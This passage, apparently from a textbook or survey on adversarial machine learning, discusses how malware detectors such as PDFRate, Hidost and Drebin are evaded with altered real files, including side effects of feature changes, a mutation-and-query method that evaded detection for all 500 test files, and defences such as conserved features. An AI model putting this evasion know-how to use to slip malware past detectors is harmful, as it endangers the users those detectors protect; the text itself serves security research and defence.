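A simpler attack copied the features of a legitimate file. It reduced the median score to 42% if the attacker knew only the features, and to 28% if the attacker also knew the training data and the algorithm. Most of the reduction therefore came from knowing some of the features. The surrogate didn't have to be accurate, since the SVM trained on the attacker's own files classified only 61% of PDFRate's training files correctly.

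All the attacked files were far on the legitimate side of the surrogate SVM's boundary, so a test on the surrogate alone would have shown complete evasion. On PDFRate itself, with a threshold of 50%, at least three quarters of the files evaded detection in all but one of the attacks.

### Side effects

Changing one feature of a real file often changes others. For example, a longer author name increases the file's size, which alters the relative positions of everything in it. For one file, the gradient attack's target values included a size of −426,760 bytes and a negative version number. The target for a certain keyword was 918 occurrences, but the finished file had 465.

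If δ is the change the attacker wants and η is the sum of the side effects, the altered file has the features x + δ + η. For a linear SVM, its score is

g(x) + w·δ + w·η

An attack in feature space makes w·δ as low as possible and ignores w·η, which can have either sign.

Šrndić and Laskov built real files to test an attack that PDFRate's developers had tested only in feature space. The attack gives a file's most informative features values typical of legitimate files. It severely reduced the detector's accuracy in feature space but was ineffective with real files. Šrndić and Laskov could modify only five of the ten most informative features, and each modification changed others.

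### Changing the file first

*Automatically Evading Classifiers* (Xu, Qi and Evans, 2016) describes a program that makes random changes to a malicious PDF file, keeps the versions that still work and get lower scores from the target classifier, and repeats the process. It doesn't use a surrogate model and needs only a rough idea of the features, but it has to obtain the target's score for every version.

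To check that an altered file still works, the program opens it in an isolated virtual machine and compares its network activity with the original's. Xu and colleagues found that a tool that recognises malicious code without confirming that it runs would accept many broken files. Šrndić and Laskov had relied on such a tool, though their changes were much less likely to break a file.

One target was a local copy of PDFRate, and the other was Hidost, an RBF SVM with 6,087 binary features that describe a document's structure. For each target, the program altered all 500 test files so that they evaded detection and still worked. Hidost's developers had designed it to resist evasion. In their own test, the mimicry attack they considered the strongest conceivable increased the number of missed files from 28 to only 30 out of 5,000.

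Xu and colleagues argue that earlier studies underestimated attackers by assuming attackers could only add content. Their program also removes and replaces content, and discards versions that no longer work. The 2013 PDF experiment allowed only additions, so it may have made the detectors look more secure than they were.

A single change was enough for 162 of the 500 files to evade PDFRate, because adding one part to a document can alter counts, lengths, positions and the file size at once. In one case, adding a few pages reduced PDFRate's score from 0.998 to 0.43.

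The 100% success rate applies to an attacker who can submit as many versions as he likes and see an exact score each time. Finding the versions that evaded PDFRate took about a week on one desktop computer. Limiting queries or showing only the verdict would probably slow the search. The 500 files also weren't a random sample, because both detectors had to flag each file at the start and the file had to work in the virtual machine.

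The success rate isn't a point on an ordinary security evaluation curve either, because nothing limited the distance between the old and new features. This is reasonable for malware, since the victim never sees the original file and the attacker therefore has no reason to stay close to it. A limit on the number of queries or changes to the file would be more realistic.

### What a real attack has to satisfy

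*Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (2019) formally describes attacks that alter real objects. Its description includes whether the altered object keeps its original behaviour and whether the alteration survives preprocessing, which is anything the defender does to the object before extracting its features.

Šrndić and Laskov's files meet the first requirement but could easily fail the second. They concede that anyone who knows what to look for can easily detect the added content. A detector that read PDF files the way an ordinary PDF viewer does would ignore this content, and the features would return to their old values. The attack did lower PDFRate's scores, but a small change to the software could undo this particular attack without retraining the classifier.

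The 2019 paper uses the formal description to identify weaknesses in earlier attacks on Android malware detectors and to design a new one. The new attack targets Drebin's linear SVM with C = 1 and Sec-SVM, which forces an attacker to change more features. How much extra work this causes depends on the side effects. If adding one component to an app changes ten features in the attacker's favour, two additions may be enough for fifteen changes. But the component may also bring features that raise the malware score, and the attacker can't always leave those out. The number of changed features therefore doesn't reliably measure the attacker's effort.

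### Does training in feature space protect against real files?

A designer can create thousands of altered feature vectors in the time it takes to build and test one altered file that still works. Training a classifier against attacks in feature space is therefore much faster, but the protection may not extend to attacks that use real files.

PDFRate's developers had proposed a simple version of this defence, which disguises some malicious training examples the way the designer expects an attacker to. Šrndić and Laskov found that it worked very well when the attacker did exactly what the designer expected, but that accuracy fell below 10% against their own attack.

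Later work found similar failures. *Improving Robustness of ML Classifiers against Realizable Evasion Attacks Using Conserved Features* (2017) reports that training against standard feature-space attacks sometimes doesn't protect well enough against real ones. *Do You Think You Can Hold Me?* (2022) repeatedly retrained Drebin's SVM on attacked apps. After retraining on feature-space attacks, the SVM still failed to recognise three kinds of altered real apps. Retraining on one of the real attacks made it highly robust against that attack, without significantly harming its performance on ordinary apps. As with PDFRate, this doesn't show how robust the SVM would be against an attack its designer hadn't anticipated.

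The 2017 paper suggests a way to make feature-space training more realistic. A conserved feature is one that the attacker can't change on its own without breaking the malware. The designer identifies these features and forbids the simulated attacker to touch them. For a linear SVM, the worst-case loss on a malicious input would then be

max(0, 1 − g(x) + e‖w_F‖_q)

where w_F contains only the weights of the features that the attacker is free to change. Training can give conserved features large weights without increasing the penalty, so the classifier comes to rely on features that the malware needs. All three classifiers with binary features in that study had conserved features, and protecting them substantially reduced the weakness. Sparse regularisation didn't find them, which makes sense because the features that best predict malware needn't be the ones it depends on.

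The definition covers changes to one feature at a time. An attacker may be able to replace several conserved features together without breaking the malware, for example by rewriting the part of the program that produces them. If so, the formula underestimates the loss he can cause.

### Data from another time or source

In the PDF experiments, a detector's accuracy also varied with the source of the data, even without an attack. An SVM trained on PDFRate's training data classified 98.5% of Šrndić and Laskov's own collection correctly. Training on their collection and testing on PDFRate's data gave the 61% mentioned above, although both SVMs were almost perfect on data from their own source. The malicious files in Šrndić and Laskov's collection were newer, so a detector trained only on recent malware may miss older kinds.

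Hidost shows a similar gap. Its developers had reported over 99.9% accuracy, but it flagged only 502 of the 1,384 working malicious files that Xu and colleagues had prepared. PDFRate flagged 1,378, but it had the advantage of training data from the same collection.

The value of a security evaluation curve at an attack budget of zero can therefore greatly overstate how well the classifier performs on files from another time or source. Regular retraining helps, and the 2019 paper describes Drebin as state of the art provided its operators retrain it frequently. But each retraining gives an attacker another chance to insert poisoned data.

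### Which way the curve is wrong

If the designer could compute the exact worst case, assuming perfect knowledge could only overstate the damage, because an attacker with perfect knowledge can do everything that an attacker with a surrogate can. In the MNIST evasion experiment, the difference between the two for the linear SVM with C = 0.01 was at most 9 percentage points. Similarly, with an exact worst case, allowing every feature vector within a given distance could only overstate the damage at that distance, because real files can produce only some of those vectors.

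Measured curves can also understate the damage an attacker could do. The poisoning attack with perfect knowledge understated the damage to the linear SVM with C = 0.01 by at least 17 points because the search got stuck. A rule meant to make an attack realistic can also forbid changes that a real attacker could make, as the additions-only rule did for PDF files. The designer should include surrogate attacks in the evaluation even when assuming perfect knowledge, and should test whether a type of change breaks the file before ruling it out.

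A test-time certificate doesn't depend on what the attacker knows. If it covers every feature vector within a given distance of the original, it also covers every working file whose features lie within that distance. But Xu and colleagues' program can change a file's features by any amount, so a certificate for small changes would not cover many of the files the program produces.
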